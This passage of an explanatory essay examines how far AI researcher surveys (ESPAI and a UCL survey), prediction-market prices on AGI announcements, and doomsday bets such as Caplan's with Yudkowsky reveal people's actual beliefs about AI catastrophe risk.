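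The experiment's participants were members of the public, and researchers may be harder to sway. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a forum post about the tournament, an FRI employee speaking personally expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. A commenter agreed but pointed out that an effect smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be large. If the format lowered experts' estimates by four orders of magnitude, their 3% would become about 1 in 330,000, and extinction from AI would look like a very different policy problem.

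Respondents' use of round numbers is another sign that the figures are approximate. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) studied health surveys that ask for probabilities, which tend to draw many "fifty-fifty" answers. People gave fewer of these when they marked a visual scale than when they typed a number, and their answers on the visual scale seemed to track their actual health slightly better. ESPAI's respondents type their numbers. Some also gave impossible answers. The probability that an event has happened by a given date cannot be lower for a later date, but Grace and colleagues had to discard milestone answers from about 200 of 2,752 people because their probabilities fell over time.

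### Who replies

The 2023 ESPAI had a response rate of 15%. If 47% of respondents say 10% or more, then about 7% of the people contacted are known to hold that view. The 85% who didn't reply could all agree or all disagree, so based on the response rate alone, the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 92%. Even under a milder bias, where researchers who would answer 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the 47% among respondents would correspond to about 31% of the whole group.

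The case against a large bias therefore rests on other evidence, including public information that Grace and colleagues collected on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

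These imbalances would distort the results only if the groups held different opinions. Respondents in industry and academia had the same median, 5%, on the extinction questions. Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates had a median of 10%, compared with 5% for Europe and North America, so underrepresenting them would lower the overall estimate. Highly cited authors answered the long-run question much like everyone else. Long experience made a little more difference, with 48% of respondents with at least 20 years in their field giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

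Nobody can look up whether a non-respondent worries about AI. The nearest substitute is a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% answered "a great deal", so committed safety researchers are unlikely to make up most of the sample. The median probability of an extinction-level outcome was still 5% among those who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", compared with 9% among those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal".

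This shows that the 5% median isn't due to enthusiasts, but not that the indifferent researchers who replied resemble the indifferent ones who didn't. The paper's appendix also contradicts itself on the related long-run question. In one table, 71% of the people who had thought more about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes a chance above 10%, but in another, the same group's median is 5%. These can't both be right, so it is safer not to cite the 71% figure.

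Paying respondents can attract people who have no interest in the topic. In a pilot, the organizers offered $50 to 5% of their mailing list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organizers extended the offer to everyone. Researchers who respond for the money are less likely to be trying to make a point about AI, although $50 presumably matters more to a doctoral student than to a senior scientist at a large company.

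Surveying a different population changes the answer far more than respondents' interest in the subject does within ESPAI. Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security gave a median probability of 25%, though for extinction or disempowerment from any cause. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* attributes part of experts' disagreement to knowledge, since many of the experts it covers had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. However, selection into the field could produce the same pattern.

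### An expert who declined to answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers on the 2023 mailing list, but he decided not to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He especially objected to the instruction to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be built, which not every researcher takes for granted. He argued that almost any result from questions like these could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis.

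Dietterich's refusal is an example of non-response bias, since he stayed away because of his opinions. The size of that bias depends on how many others did the same. In its replies to critics, which do not mention Dietterich by name, AI Impacts points out that the invitation said nothing about risk, so most people could object to the questions only after opening the survey. In 2023, 492 people, about 15% of those who opened it, left without answering anything. Even if all of them would have answered below 10%, including them would lower the share answering at least 10% on the general version only from 47% to about 40%. Almost everyone who started answering finished the survey, which would be surprising if the extinction questions were driving people away.

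Some people could have guessed the subject without opening the survey, because the invitation named some of the organizers and linked to their earlier surveys. In 2022, Grace varied the logos and affiliations on the invitations, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its concern about AI. Response rates were similar across the combinations of logos, though she cautions that this was not a careful experiment. In 2024, the organizers gave people who didn't respond a link to explain why. Only twelve out of tens of thousands did, too few to draw conclusions from, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

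Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the survey over-represents junior people, who get less email. The citation data support her suspicion about who replies, but also suggest that it makes little difference to the results. She also complained that the list of venues omits the main conferences on AI ethics. Grace and colleagues found that adding four venues in 2023 barely changed the answers, moving the 50% date for HLMI by about three months. But none of the four specializes in ethics, so we can't infer from this how AI ethics researchers would have answered.

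The version of the question that assumes HLMI produced the lowest estimates, which counts against Dietterich's point about that assumption, at least as far as the numbers are concerned. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part in the survey and later regretted it, objected that it doesn't specify how extinction would come about. But the version that names a broad cause, loss of control, produced the highest estimates.

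These checks don't answer Dietterich's broader objection. If asking about extinction leads people to treat it as a serious possibility, every version of the question will have that effect, and a perfect response rate would not remove it. Grace replied in Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. AI Impacts concedes that the answers are rough estimates and not highly reliable, but defends them as evidence against the claim people used to make that nobody who works in AI is worried about this. The survey seems good enough for that purpose, but using the 5% in a cost-benefit calculation would require much more confidence in the number.

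### Asking what worries researchers most

One way around the problem is to let researchers bring up extinction themselves. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that a University College London team ran in the summer of 2024. The team invited 99,516 researchers with AI-related papers on a preprint server and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", had an empty box for the answer. The team sorted the 3,718 responses by hand into about 50 categories, allowing up to three per response. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. The most common category was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

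Karanam, a member of the survey team, concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey suggests AI researchers are not concerned. That doesn't follow, because the 3.4% is the share of people whose *greatest* worry is existential risk, whereas ESPAI's 5% is the probability given by the median respondent. If every researcher gave extinction a 5% chance but worried more about misinformation, ESPAI's median would be 5% and the share naming extinction in the open question would be zero. Ines, the hypothetical researcher, gives an extinction-level outcome 5% and a smaller AI disaster 95%, so she might well answer the open question with the smaller disaster.

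The same survey shows how much it matters to limit respondents to one worry. In the open question, 8.8% named misinformation. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% ticked misinformation and fake news on a list of possible harms, where they could tick as many as they liked. The low share in the open question therefore doesn't mean that AI researchers are unconcerned about misinformation.

The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team drew its categories, which count "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. The example for disempowerment is a response about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which is close to what ESPAI counts as an extinction-level outcome. The four categories add up to 10.4%, but that is an upper limit, because one response can fall into several categories and many worries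 about control don't involve extinction.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticize ESPAI for treating researchers as forecasters and leaving no room for other ways of framing risk. AI Impacts considers the London survey weaker on participation. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The responses they analysed amount to 4.3% of the people invited. They offered no payment, and they acknowledge that people who like answering such questions probably don't represent the field perfectly. Their sample is also broader than ESPAI's because it includes scientists who apply AI in other disciplines and social scientists who study it, so the two surveys' results would probably differ somewhat even with the same questions.

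Similar questions did get similar answers, though. When ESPAI's respondents rated eleven scenarios in 2023, the spread of false information came top, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. In the London survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 68% of ESPAI's respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. A 2022 survey of computational linguists, cited by Grace and colleagues, used a third format, and 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. So the share of researchers who are "worried about AI catastrophe" could be 3%, 36% or about half, depending on whether "worried" means naming catastrophe as their top worry, agreeing that it is plausible, or giving it a probability of at least 10%.

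The open question does raise a doubt about how firmly people hold the 5%. A 5% chance of losing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so someone who ranked dangers by expected deaths would readily put extinction above misinformation. Few researchers seem to. Like most people, they may not worry in proportion to expected deaths, or the 5% may be a polite way of saying "I can't exclude it". In ESPAI, 55% of the respondents who were asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI are due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research, which points towards the second explanation. A survey could test this by putting the open question and the probability question to the same people, in random order, and checking whether those who answer 5% or 10% ever mention extinction before they are asked about it.

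## Does a prediction market price equal the probability its traders believe?

Unlike a careless survey respondent, a trader who pays too much for a contract loses money. But a market gives one price instead of the individual answers a survey collects, so inferring what traders believe from that price requires assumptions about how they trade.

### How trading sets a price

A YES contract and a NO contract on the same event are together worth exactly $1 at settlement, because one of them has to pay. If Ines, the hypothetical researcher, wants to buy YES at 12 cents, someone else must be willing to pay 88 cents for NO, and the platform holds their combined dollar until the outcome is known. If people want more YES contracts at that price than others will match with NO, the unmatched buyers have to offer more, and the price rises until the two sides balance. Traders can also sell their contracts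 before the outcome is known.

The number a platform displays may not be a price at which anyone traded. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* at one point displayed 18% for a valuation between $1.75 trillion and $2 trillion. Buying YES cost 21 cents and buying NO cost 85 cents, which amounts to selling YES for 15 cents. The 18% was the midpoint between 15 and 21, and a trader who put the probability anywhere in that range had no reason to trade.

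### Traders who care only about expected winnings

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, the economist Manski (2005) complained that people who read prices as probabilities had given only imprecise arguments for doing so. He then worked out what can be inferred from a price about traders' beliefs in a simple case. His traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care about their average winnings and not the danger of losing everything. Each has a fixed budget that is unrelated to her belief and too small to move the price.

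A risk-neutral trader who thinks YES is too cheap expects to gain on every contract, so she spends her whole budget on it. If she thinks YES is too expensive, she spends everything on NO. Let p be the price of YES in dollars, y the budget, and s the share of traders who think the event more likely than p. Each YES buyer gets y/p contracts and each NO buyer gets y/(1 − p). Every YES needs a matching NO, so:

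s · y/p = (1 − s) · y/(1 − p)

The only solution is s = p, so at a price of 10 cents, 10% of the traders believe the probability is above 10% and 90% believe it is lower. Suppose 100 traders have $9 each. Ten of them buy 90 YES contracts each, and the other ninety buy 10 NO contracts each, for a total of 900 YES and 900 NO contracts. The small group can balance the large one because a dollar buys nine times as many YES contracts as NO contracts.

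We can therefore infer from the price how many traders are on each side of it, but not how far their beliefs are from it. At a price of 10 cents, the average belief could be anywhere between 1% and 19%. It is lowest if the 90% of traders below the price think the event impossible and the other 10% are barely above the price. It is highest if the 90% are barely below the price and the 10% are certain the event will happen. For any price p, the lower bound is (1 − p) · 0 + p · p, or p², and the upper bound is (1 − p) · p + p · 1, or 2p − p².

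| Price of YES | Lowest possible average belief | Highest possible average belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 10 cents | 1% | 19% |
| 50 cents | 25% | 75% |
| 90 cents | 81% | 99% |

Manski concludes that prices near 0 and 1 are the most informative about average beliefs, which is right if we measure the range of possible averages in percentage points. For a rare disaster, the ratio between the highest and lowest possible averages usually matters more, and by that measure low prices are the least informative. The ratio is 3 at a price of 50 cents and about 200 at a price of 1 cent.

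If traders' budgets are related to their beliefs, the same equation holds if we count dollars instead of people. For example, if one enthusiast who puts the probability at 60% brings 30% of the money, and everyone else puts it at 2%, the price settles at 30 cents, even though no trader believes the probability is 30%.

Traders may also learn from the price itself. Manski shows that this leaves the price unchanged as long as nobody's belief crosses it. A trader who lowers her estimate from 40% to 25% after seeing a price of 10 cents still puts her whole budget into YES. An outsider watching the price would therefore not notice that the traders' beliefs had moved closer together.

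### When the price does equal the average belief

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that Manski's case is the worst one. Real people rarely stake everything they have on a small difference of opinion. The traders in their main model have logarithmic utility, which means that losing half their wealth hurts as much as doubling it would please them. Such a trader with wealth y and belief q buys this many YES contracts:

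x = y · (q − p) / (p · (1 − p))

A negative number means she takes the NO side. At a price of 10 cents, a trader with $100 who believes 20% buys 111 YES contracts for about $11 and keeps the rest of her money. Two others with $100 each, who believe 8% and 2%, take the NO side of 22 and 89 contracts, which together match her 111. The price equals the average of the three beliefs, 10%, because each trader's position is proportional to the gap between her belief and the price, and those gaps cancel out only at the average.

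The result holds only under several conditions, including that traders' wealth is unrelated to their beliefs. Otherwise, the price is an average of beliefs weighted by wealth. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that this could improve the forecast if people with a history of good judgement have grown richer. The event must also affect traders' finances only through the bet. This is doubtful for AI, since a programmer who expects to lose her job to it might buy YES as insurance, even at a price above her own estimate of the probability.

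Wolfers and Zitzewitz simulated markets whose traders had other attitudes to risk, to see how much those attitudes matter. When beliefs were spread evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average belief. The gap grew when they doubled the spread, and it was largest for prices near $0 and $1. The price moved towards 50 cents when traders were bolder and towards $0 or $1 when they were more cautious.

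They also compared prices with stated beliefs where they could find both. The largest data set came from a free contest in which an average of about 1,320 players estimated the chance of victory in each American football game, making 1.4 million forecasts in total. Market prices for the same games were close to the average or median forecast, though somewhat more extreme. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush traded at 55 cents, while about 62% of people in polls thought he was the likelier winner. Under every combination of assumptions they tried, these two figures implied that people on average put Bush's chance of winning between 54% and 59%.

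Beliefs about AI risk vary far more than beliefs about a football game, and many are close to zero. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that prices work less well in both situations. ESPAI's 2024 answers on extinction (median 10%, mean 18.3%, with 26% of respondents at 25% or more) show how much this could matter. Suppose these respondents traded on their answers with equal budgets, ignoring that nobody could collect on extinction. Traders with logarithmic utility would settle at the mean, about 18 cents. Risk-neutral traders would settle at about 25 cents, where the share of people with higher estimates roughly equals the price. Both prices are far above the median that headlines would report.

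### The cost of waiting

Neither model accounts for the delay before a contract settles. Suppose everyone believes an event has a 3% chance, the contract settles in ten years, and money in the market earns nothing but would earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar invested elsewhere grows to 1.04¹⁰, or about $1.48, so a dollar paid out in ten years is worth about 68 cents today.

A YES contract is then worth 0.03 / 1.48, or about 2 cents, to a risk-neutral buyer. A NO contract is worth 0.97 / 1.48, or about 66 cents, and buying NO at 66 cents is equivalent to selling YES at 34 cents. At any YES price between 2 and 34 cents, nobody wants to buy either side. The platform could therefore display 30% for years even if every user believes the probability is 3%.

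Disagreement between traders doesn't easily solve this. Two people will put up a dollar between them only if the amount one would pay for YES and the amount the other would pay for NO add up to at least a dollar. If they have to wait ten years for the payout, their probabilities must differ by at least 48 percentage points. A market like that would attract people who are nearly certain and leave out someone like Ines, who thinks disaster is unlikely but possible.

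The calculation assumes that people hold their contracts to the end. Some will buy because they expect to sell at a higher price next month, but they are then betting on what other traders will think. The problem is minor for short contracts. With one year to go, nobody trades at prices between about 3 and 7 cents.

A platform can shrink the band by paying interest on money tied up in positions. Kalshi introduced this in 2024, and Polymarket later did so for selected long-running contracts. If the platform in the example paid 3% a year on the purchase price, the band would run from about 3 to 13 cents. If it paid the full 4%, the band would disappear and the price would be 3 cents. Paying interest only on idle cash doesn't help, because the trader stops earning it when she buys a contract.

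### Do events happen as often as their prices suggest?

Researchers can't observe traders' beliefs directly, but once contracts have settled, they can check whether events priced at 10 cents happened about 10% of the time. The best-known deviation from this pattern is the favourite-longshot bias, the tendency for contracts on unlikely outcomes to be priced too high and those on likely outcomes too low.

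Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for this bias in 588 million Polymarket trades made by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have earned if held until settlement. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, and purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents per dollar. With a 19.3% loss, a 5-cent contract would pay off about 4% of the time. However, the margin of error for purchases below 10 cents includes zero loss.

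The result also depends on how Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe weighted the contracts. Polymarket lists related contracts under one heading, such as one for each candidate in an election. Longshots lost 6.3% when every contract had equal weight, but gained 4.1% when every heading did. Longshot returns tended to be worse under headings with many contracts and under those on which people spent the most. The bias was consistent in politics and cryptocurrency, but longshots made money in sports. In technology, the category closest to AI, the pattern changed with the weighting.

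Losses on longshot contracts were no smaller under headings where traders can tie up less money by using the same collateral for several contracts. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that collateral costs keep longshot prices high. But most of these contracts run for days or weeks, so the result is weak evidence about a ten-year contract.

For calibration by subject and horizon, Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le estimates how the odds implied by a price relate to the odds at which events really happened:

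true odds = eᵃ · (price odds)ᵇ

If a = 0 and b = 1, prices are accurate. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, which is the favourite-longshot pattern. On Kalshi, the average b across all contract types was 0.99 in the last hour before settlement and 1.32 more than a month before. Political prices were too close to 50 cents at almost every length of time before settlement, with b reaching 1.83. A political contract at 70 cents a week before settlement corresponded to a probability of about 83%. Weather prices were too far from 50 cents in the last two days before settlement.

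For prices quoted more than a month ahead, Le reports values of b from 0.96 for entertainment to 1.74 for sports. Leaving aside the correction a, a 10-cent price would imply a probability of about 11% in entertainment, 7% in finance, 5% in weather or cryptocurrency, and 2% in politics or sports. Le has no category for AI, so it is unclear which value of b applies to an AI contract. Roughly half of the raw variation in b may be noise. Le also leaves out prices below 5 cents, where a market on an AI catastrophe would probably trade.

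In political contracts on Kalshi, the prices of trades of more than 100 contracts were further from the true odds than those of single-contract trades (b of 1.74 against 1.19), although the difference is not reliable on Polymarket. According to HR NEWS (2026), the advocacy group Campaign for Accountability found the opposite bias in *Betting on the Ballot*, its analysis of 645 primary elections on Kalshi. It reported that underdogs in competitive races won about 30% more often than prices on the day before had implied. The group chose which races to call competitive, so Le's much larger sample deserves more weight, but the disagreement is a reason not to apply a single correction to every price.

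These studies compare prices with events, and a bias in prices isn't necessarily a bias in beliefs. Traders may overestimate small chances, or they may judge them correctly and enjoy the gamble. The arithmetic of trading can also produce the bias. If risk-neutral traders' beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 20%, the average belief is 10% but the price is 16.7 cents, because 16.7% of traders believe the probability is higher than 16.7%. Manski notes that the economist Mukhtar Ali proposed a similar explanation for horse races in 1977. Correcting a price for past bias gives a better forecast of the event, but the uncorrected price reflects what traders believed only if the bias came from overestimating small chances.

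### What the AGI contracts pay for

Polymarket has a contract called "OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027". According to a June 2026 snapshot on the data site Struct, 504 traders had traded about $78,000 in it. The contract had $9,139 of liquidity, and YES traded at 11.5 to 13 cents. The latest 25 entries in the trading record covered about six days and totaled less than $300, and two accounts appeared in 14 of them. In effect, a few people trading small sums with one another set the price.

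Contracts on which company leads the field attract far more money. The same page listed one on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of that month, with $1.82 million traded. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) reports $8.72 million by 14 August in Kalshi's market on the best AI at the end of the year, where Anthropic's Claude stood at 66%. That market is settled by LM Arena, a public ranking whose visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer, so traders are predicting which chatbot will be most popular with those voters.

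The AGI contract's $78,000 of trading is close to the $82,000 median that Asterisk magazine reports for Kalshi and Polymarket contracts that track risks such as wars and bank failures. The magazine also found that contracts with more trading tended to be more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days, but not if they were shorter. Low trading is therefore a reason to be cautious about the price of a year-long contract.

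The resolution criteria are a bigger problem than the small sums. YES pays if OpenAI or an official representative "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence (AGI)" by the end of 2026. The criteria don't define AGI or require anyone to check the claim. Kalshi has a similar series. In April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* showed it at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The title refers to achieving AGI, but the rules again require only an announcement from OpenAI.

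The chance of an announcement has two parts:

P(announcement) = P(AGI) · P(announcement if AGI) + P(no AGI) · P(announcement if no AGI)

Two traders can both think YES is worth 12 cents even though one thinks AGI is ten times as likely as the other does. The first gives AGI a 20% chance by the deadline and thinks OpenAI would announce it half the time, which contributes 10 percentage points, then adds 2 points for the chance of a false claim. The second gives AGI a 2% chance, which contributes 1 point, and adds 11 points because she expects the company to exaggerate.

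OpenAI's reasons for making an announcement can also change without any change in its technology. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) describes how the company's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would once have ended when OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. Under the terms in force since 27 April 2026, the payments run until 2030 regardless of technical progress. This change removed a financial reason to declare AGI, and possibly a legal reason to be careful with the word. That day, a trader could have raised or lowered her estimate of the chance of an announcement without learning anything about AI.

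The contract's wording was tested on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the briefing for the new model GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Asked about AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Brockman is plainly an official representative, and a trader holding YES could argue that the two remarks together amount to an announcement. A trader holding NO could answer that he gave a personal opinion and that welcoming an era is not the same as claiming to have built AGI. The company's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Tech Trenches points out that the launch materials didn't show that Astra meets this definition, though the contract doesn't require them to.

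That same month, Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported a blunter claim from the head of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, that AGI had arrived. Huang's claim cannot settle the contract because he doesn't speak for OpenAI.

Polymarket's criteria for deciding such cases name official information from OpenAI as the main source but also allow a consensus of credible reporting. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) notes that the criteria don't specify which prevails if the two conflict. An approved user proposes an outcome through a system called UMA, and it stands unless someone disputes it, in which case holders of UMA's digital token vote. Anyone buying YES after Brockman's remarks was therefore betting partly on how strangers would interpret his words. A trader could sensibly have bought YES while sure that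 Astra falls short of AGI, or NO while sure that it is AGI.

### How easily someone could move the price

Polymarket's AGI contract had only $9,139 of liquidity in the June copy, so someone with a stake in an AI company could probably have moved its price a long way with a few thousand dollars.

The usual defence of markets is that traders can profit by correcting a manipulated price. Suppose someone pushes YES from 12 to 24 cents. A trader who still believes the probability is 12% can buy NO for 76 cents and expect 88 cents back, a gain of about 16% in the half-year or so before the contract ends. If enough traders notice, they will buy NO until the price returns to normal, profiting at the manipulator's expense. In a small market, though, the total profit available may be a few hundred dollars, which is not much for someone who first has to study the rules and judge the risk that the contract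 will settle in an unexpected way.

Even this defence fails for distant events. If the contract had ten years to run and paid no interest, an expected payout of 88 cents would be worth only about 59 cents today, so nobody who put the probability at 12% would pay 76 cents for it and hold it to the end. The manipulator could raise the price to about 40 cents before such a trader had reason to bet against her. Others might still bet that the price would fall sooner, but they would have to guess when she would run out of money or give up.

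People can also fake trading activity by buying from themselves through several accounts (wash trading). Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe excluded purchases by accounts that did most of their business with very few partners, a possible sign of wash trading. Such accounts made up 17.7% of the total but only 3.9% of the money spent, so faked trades probably don't dominate Polymarket as a whole. But a few faked trades could still make up a large share of a contract with $78,000 of trading. Company staff are a separate concern because they may know when an announcement is coming.

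### Play money and no money

Of the two real-money platforms, Kalshi is a federally regulated US exchange, while Polymarket is open to users around the world, who trade under pseudonyms through digital wallets. One person can have several wallets, so even the count of 504 traders in the AGI contract may be too high. Kalshi's prices run from 1 to 99 cents, so it cannot display a probability as low as the 0.38% that superforecasters gave to extinction from AI. Polymarket lists some contracts at fractions of a cent.

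Unlike Kalshi and Polymarket, the play-money market Manifold lets users write their own questions, so it covers many AI topics that would never attract enough gamblers. Users lose no bank interest by holding play money for ten years, but they can't use that money on other questions in the meantime, so a milder version of the waiting problem remains. Users' influence on prices still depends on their wealth, but that wealth is earned on Manifold, much of it by forecasting well.

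Play-money markets can work surprisingly well. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe two mock players in a 2003 football contest, one copying prices from a real-money market and the other from a play-money market. They finished seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000. Unlike questions about AGI, however, football games give quick and frequent feedback.

Some traders may be AI programs. FutureSearch, the Asterisk writer's company, put AI forecasters on Manifold in January 2024 and says they outperformed most human traders. As such programs spread, a market price becomes partly an average of language models' estimates, and less useful as evidence of what any group of people believes.

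Metaculus has no trading. Each forecaster enters a probability, and the platform combines the entries and scores them later. Scoring can reward honest forecasts, as it did in the football contest. A player who gave a team probability r received 100 − 400(1 − r)² points if the team won and 100 − 400r² if it lost. Under this rule, players maximize their expected score by reporting their true belief. Someone who believes a team has a 10% chance of winning can expect 64 points for answering 10%, 60 for answering 0% and none for answering 50%.

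Prizes for the top few places weaken this incentive, because they reward unusual answers that happen to be right. About 40% of the football players answered 0% or 100% in at least a tenth of their games, which was a losing strategy. Forecasters do have an advantage over traders on distant questions, because they can answer 3% on a ten-year question without tying up money or needing someone to take the other side.

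Metaculus can also show how far forecasters disagree. For its question about an AI-caused disaster before 2032, the public could see both the median forecast of 75% and the mean of 64.1%. Under Manski's assumptions, a market price of 75 cents would have been compatible with an average belief anywhere from 56% to 94%. Individual forecasts show what a group believes better than a market price does, provided the forecasters take the question seriously without money at stake.

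Whether real money makes the forecasts more accurate is still open. A former chief technology officer of Metaculus, writing in Asterisk, found too few questions in common to compare Kalshi and Polymarket with Manifold and Metaculus. He concludes that the real-money platforms haven't demonstrated an advantage. The platforms' AGI questions also differ, because Manifold's traders were betting on AGI itself and the others on an announcement by OpenAI. The Information reported that Manifold's traders thought AGI equally likely to arise before or after 2036, while Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing it within the next year.

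## Can people bet on human extinction?

A trader who correctly bets on human extinction will not be alive to collect the winnings, unlike one who correctly bets on an OpenAI announcement.

### Why YES is worth nothing

Suppose a platform lists a binary contract on human extinction by 2040. Let q be a trader's probability of extinction and p the price of YES. If humanity survives, a YES buyer loses p. If it dies out, the platform owes her a dollar that she cannot collect or spend. Her expected useful winnings are therefore

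q · 0 − (1 − q) · p

which is negative at any price above zero. A NO buyer pays 1 − p and gains p if humanity survives. She loses her stake if humanity dies out, but unless she would have spent the money before the end, keeping it would not have helped her. Her expected useful winnings are (1 − q) · p, which is positive at any price above zero. A self-interested trader should prefer NO whether she thinks extinction 1% likely or 90% likely, so a price of zero is compatible with both beliefs.

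A weaker version of the problem affects contracts on events that merely tend to precede a catastrophe. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* illustrates it with a toy model that amounts to six equally likely cases. A contract pays $1 in three of them and nothing in two, and in the last case the buyer doesn't care about money. She ignores that case, so she values the contract at 3/5 of a dollar, or 60 cents, although it pays only half the time. The other side also wins half the time but is worth only 40 cents to her, because one of its three wins comes in the case she ignores. If that case stands for a world that is about to end, the market underprices the bad event.

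Prices on extinction contracts can still stay above zero. If YES trades at 3 cents on a contract that closes in 2040, traders who want to push the price down must buy NO at 97 cents and wait until 2040 to earn 3 cents, which few people would do. On Manifold, users may also spend mana, the site's play money, on YES to state an opinion or to sell later to someone more worried.

Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists several markets on human extinction. One is titled "If AI kills everyone, how will it do it?" When he wrote, the leading answer was a gradual monopolization of resources, followed by an engineered pandemic. Nobody can win that bet, because the market has a correct answer only if everyone is dead. A reader commented that such markets are in effect "mana-weighted polls". They are odd polls, since people choose whether to take part, see the current result before answering, and count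 for more if they have more mana.

### Paying the believer first

The usual way around the payout problem is for the sceptic to pay in advance. He gives the believer X now, and she repays a larger amount R after T years if the world still exists. If it doesn't, she has had the use of the money in the meantime.

Let d be her probability of doom within the T years and r the real interest rate. She expects to repay R with probability 1 − d, which is worth (1 − d) · R / (1 + r)^T today. The bet breaks even for her when this equals X, which gives

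d = 1 − X(1 + r)^T / R

If her probability is higher than this threshold, she gains on average. A sceptic who would otherwise have spent the money gains if his probability is lower. Even in the ideal case, the bet shows only that her probability is above the threshold and his is below it.

The best-known example is a bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if nonaligned AI has not ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface at that time.

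Interest over 13 years greatly changes the probability that the bet implies. If we ignore interest, "$100 against $200" suggests that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 50% or more. The last column of the table assumes an 80% chance that Yudkowsky pays if he loses, so it replaces R in the formula with 0.8R.

| Real interest rate | What $100 grows to in 13 years | Break-even probability of doom | Break-even with an 80% chance of repayment |
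|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $114 | 43% | 29% |
| 3% | $147 | 27% | 8% |
| 5.5% | $201 | About 0% | Below 0% |

Caplan calls it primarily a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money without Yudkowsky. If he would have saved the $100 anyway, his probability of doom doesn't matter, because he ends up with $200 instead of $114 or $147 if the world survives and has no use for the money if it doesn't. So we can infer very little about his beliefs from his side of the bet.

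The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage either if the world ended. A believer who can borrow from a bank at 3% also wouldn't have to repay after doomsday, and would owe $147 instead of $200 if she is wrong. If she takes the bet anyway, she either can't get the bank loan or has some other motive.

Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he was also half-jokingly trying to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his. He stressed that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance" on his part. The stakes were also trivial for both men. Another commenter thought that if Caplan wasn't paid, the most likely reason would be that one of them forgot or didn't bother.

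Nine years later, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, with Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Caplan paid $250 and gets back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date in 2030. Because the bet runs for less than four years, the interest rate hardly affects the break-even probability, which is between about 44% and 48%. Colbourn is in effect borrowing at a real rate of at least 19% a year, so this bet is much harder to explain as an ordinary loan than the first.

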